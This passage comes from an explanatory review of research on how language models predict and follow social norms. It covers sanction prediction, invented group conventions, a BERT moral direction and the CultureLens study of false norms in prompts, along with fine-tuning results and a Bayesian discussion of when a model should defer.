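The researchers then simplified the task to judging whether an observer would impose any sanction. They scored the models with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every such case without false alarms. The average score fell from about 0.7 or 0.8 (the paper gives both figures) for family and friends to 0.48 for strangers.

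Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. When Claude predicted that strangers would react with hostility, it was right 80% of the time, but it found only 73% of the hostile reactions. Llama 4 Scout found 96% of them, but its predictions of hostility were right only 69% of the time. If someone asks whether an orange shirt will offend, Claude might give too little warning and Llama too much.

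Human raters did better under the same scoring. Compared with the majority of the others, each rater made about as many misses as false alarms. But individuals disagreed a good deal, especially about emotions, and they were predicting reactions rather than observing them. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If these raters did too, the models are even further from how people behave.

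Rai and colleagues suggest that the training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint, which would be another case of reporting bias. They also suspect assistant training, which may reward decisive answers and open condemnation. They tested only models with such training, so they can't separate the two causes.

### Learning an invented convention

An invented rule tests the mimicry argument most directly, because no training text contains it. *Reading the Room* adds a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to a group that debates difficult exam questions. The group follows a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and two established members refuse to share their reasoning with anyone who breaks it. Their reasoning improves the model's answers, so the model benefits from learning the rule.

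Remembering earlier debates was not enough, even with a Claude Sonnet model as the newcomer. Performance improved when the researchers added a separate component that examined the conversations and edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group. Some versions of the component only imitated the other members' style, while others first wrote down a guess at the rule or compared messages the group had accepted with ones it had rejected. Success still varied widely with the kind of rule and the model the component used.

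The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the rule was to include one symbol, but members also used a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish" out of habit. The component inferred that every response must contain all four. In the invented village, the same mistake would be to treat the hat as required along with the thread.

Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, and a model that can observe only two other members can't easily tell a habit from a rule. So the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used many of them, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Preschoolers copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, according to research the paper cites. The models mostly kept copying and ran out of words. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they had used for the component,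 answer accuracy and obedience to the rule both fell by more than half. The word limit itself may explain some of that fall, but a model that had identified the rule could have saved words by skipping the sonnet.

Larger models can do better in a more natural setting. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) gave eight models transcripts of group chats and asked for the next message. Each group followed an unstated rule, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word or meeting bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy. The transcript included two or three examples of the rule. The table shows the share of 38 scenarios in which at least two of a model's three replies followed the rule, with and without a hint that the group might have a repeated pattern or norm.

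| Model | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

The hint didn't name the rule, so Gemini and Claude Fable 5 must have worked it out from the transcript. This is strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat the manners of the people who supplied their training data, because the team kept only scenarios in which an ordinary polite reply broke the rule. The team used an earlier Gemini model to choose those scenarios, which may have exaggerated Gemini's improvement. The judge was also a Gemini model, but it agreed with a human checker on 85% of replies and was stricter than the human.

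A critic could still call this a more flexible kind of imitation. When Winiarek and colleagues told models to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern, some scored almost perfectly, so a model can pass the test without knowing what a rule is for. The chats also contained no competing habits like "velmish". Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have not yet been tested on chats with such habits, a harder test that would show whether they can tell a group's rule from one member's quirk.

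### A direction for right and wrong

Researchers can also look inside a model. In an early and much-cited example, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, a language model from 2018. A version of BERT turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The team put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which the resulting points varied most. To score a new phrase, they multiplied its numbers, **u**, by the direction, **m**, and added up the products:

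score = **u** · **m**.

They rescaled the scores so that killing people got −1. Across questions about ordinary acts, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. "Killing time" scored 0.4, so the direction reflected more than the verb. Nobody had trained BERT to make moral judgements, so it had learned something about what people approve of from ordinary text.

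Some scores differed from people's judgments. Eating meat got −0.6, almost as low as eating humans at −0.7, although people were neutral or favourable about eating meat. Helping old people got only 0.1 and greeting a friend 0.8, although people approved strongly of both. The direction also accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the chosen verbs. When the team started from randomly chosen verbs, the resulting direction matched people's answers moderately or not at all.

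Such a direction can show that a model's internal numbers contain information related to approval, but not that the model uses this information when it answers, or that the information concerns morality rather than, say, how pleasant an act sounds. Liga and colleagues later found that removing an internal signal for morality barely changed most models' verdicts. A single score for the orange shirt would also leave out the reason, the exceptions and the likely reactions. Schramowski and colleagues said they did not aim to show that such systems understand morality.

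*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews later work that found similar information about particular moral concerns in the middle layers of newer models. (Layers are the successive steps in which a model processes text.) It also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity, which suggests that having this information doesn't guarantee a stable view.

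### When the prompt contradicts what a model knows

In an October 2026 study, Arif and colleagues go further by changing what happens inside a model and observing the effect on its answers. Their benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries and, like NormAd, is based on the Cultural Atlas. Each scenario has a true norm and a false one that contradicts it. For example, the true norm for Indonesia is that a host should put a wrapped birthday present aside and open it later, and the false one is that people open presents immediately.

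The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. When the prompt named only the country, 58% to 75% of their free-form advice matched the Atlas. With the true norm added, the share rose to between 93% and 96%. With the false norm added instead, it fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen.

To find out when a model accepts the false norm, the researchers used probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal numbers. Here the probe used the numbers from just before the model wrote its first word to predict whether the answer would resist the norm. Given one answer that resisted and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 79% of the time for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 92% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A similar formula based only on the words of the prompt scored 65% to 68%. So whether a model would resist was largely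 determined before it began to write. Naming the country improved the probe's predictions only slightly, which suggests that the stated norm mattered more than what the model had learned about the country.

A probe shows only a correlation, so the team intervened in the models' processing. They stopped Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false norm while answering, either in every layer or in a few. They also replaced the internal numbers at those words with averages from the description of the situation. The second method also worked on Qwen, whose design mostly rules out the first.

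The most informative cases are those where the model gave the right advice when told only the country. In these cases, Llama did not follow the false norm 25.5% of the time, which rose to 88.9% once the researchers blocked the norm in every layer. Gemma's rate rose from 17.6% to 85.7%. Blocking helped much less where the models had not given the right advice from the country alone. The false norm had therefore overridden the models' knowledge without erasing it.

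This recovery is not surprising, because blocking a sentence everywhere is close to deleting it. The more informative result is that blocking the norm in four of Llama's 32 layers, or six of Gemma's 48, had most of the same effect. The models also took in true norms at the same depth as false ones, with little sign that they checked either against what they had already learned. As with units of measurement, they had learned relevant information but did not use it.

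The way the prompt presented the false norm did affect the models' advice. The table shows how often that advice still matched the Atlas with each way of introducing the norm.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated without a source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by the user's own doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

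Qwen seemed fairly robust until the claim came with a respectable source, and then it accepted it as readily as the other models did. This matters for assistants that look things up, because a retrieved page usually comes with a source. Of the answers that didn't match the Atlas, only 5% to 14% warned the user of any doubt.

### What fine-tuning changes

Arif and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each model. They trained one on good advice for prompts that named only the country. They also trained the other on prompts that included values, true norms and false norms, teaching it to correct the false norms before answering. The table shows how much of each model's advice matched the Atlas after fine-tuning.

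| Model | Training | Country only | With true norm | With false norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 58.6% | 93.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama | Country only | 70.4% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama | With false norms | 70.1% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma | None | 63.9% | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemma | Country only | 73.9% | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemma | With false norms | 71.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen | None | 73.7% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
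| Qwen | Country only | 78.2% | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen | With false norms | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

Teaching the models more about each country improved the advice they gave on their own, but it also made them even more likely to follow the prompt when it was wrong. Training with false norms fixed most of this problem, and it worked about equally well for eight countries left out of the training. The models had evidently learned how to handle claims in a prompt, since they couldn't have learned those countries' customs from the training examples.

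Internal measurements support this. After this training, true and false norms produced much more distinct patterns inside the models. Erasing a false norm changed the models' answers about half as much as before in Llama and Qwen, and about a third as much in Gemma. But the models also followed true norms less often, by 5 to 7 points.

### When a model should believe what it is told

CultureLens counts every concession to a contradictory norm as a failure, because the team made all those norms false. In ordinary use such a norm may be true, so how far a model should defer depends on how sure it is and how reliable the source is.

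Suppose a model is 90% sure that Indonesian hosts put presents aside, and a user says that they open them at once. If claims like the user's are right 80% of the time, the chance that this one is true is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31,

so the model should keep its answer and perhaps mention the disagreement. If the claim comes from a guide that is right 95% of the time, the chance rises to 0.68 and the model should change its mind. A model that is only 58% sure, roughly Llama's rate of good advice, should give way to either source. Trusting a guide more than hearsay is therefore sensible, and so is some of the deference that CultureLens penalises. The fault lies in giving so little weight to the model's own knowledge when that knowledge is good.

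Conventions add another reason to defer, because the people who follow a convention can change it. A model may have good grounds to doubt someone who says "Indonesians open presents immediately", since that is a claim about a whole country. But someone who says "In our family we open presents immediately" is in a position to know, and a guest at their house should expect to do the same. The Atlas can't contradict them, because it only describes countries as wholes.

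Training a model to resist false claims can blur this difference. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models became less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario, and that such a model might dismiss someone describing a real custom of their own community. For example, it could advise a mourner to wear black even after the mourner explains that the family has asked for orange.
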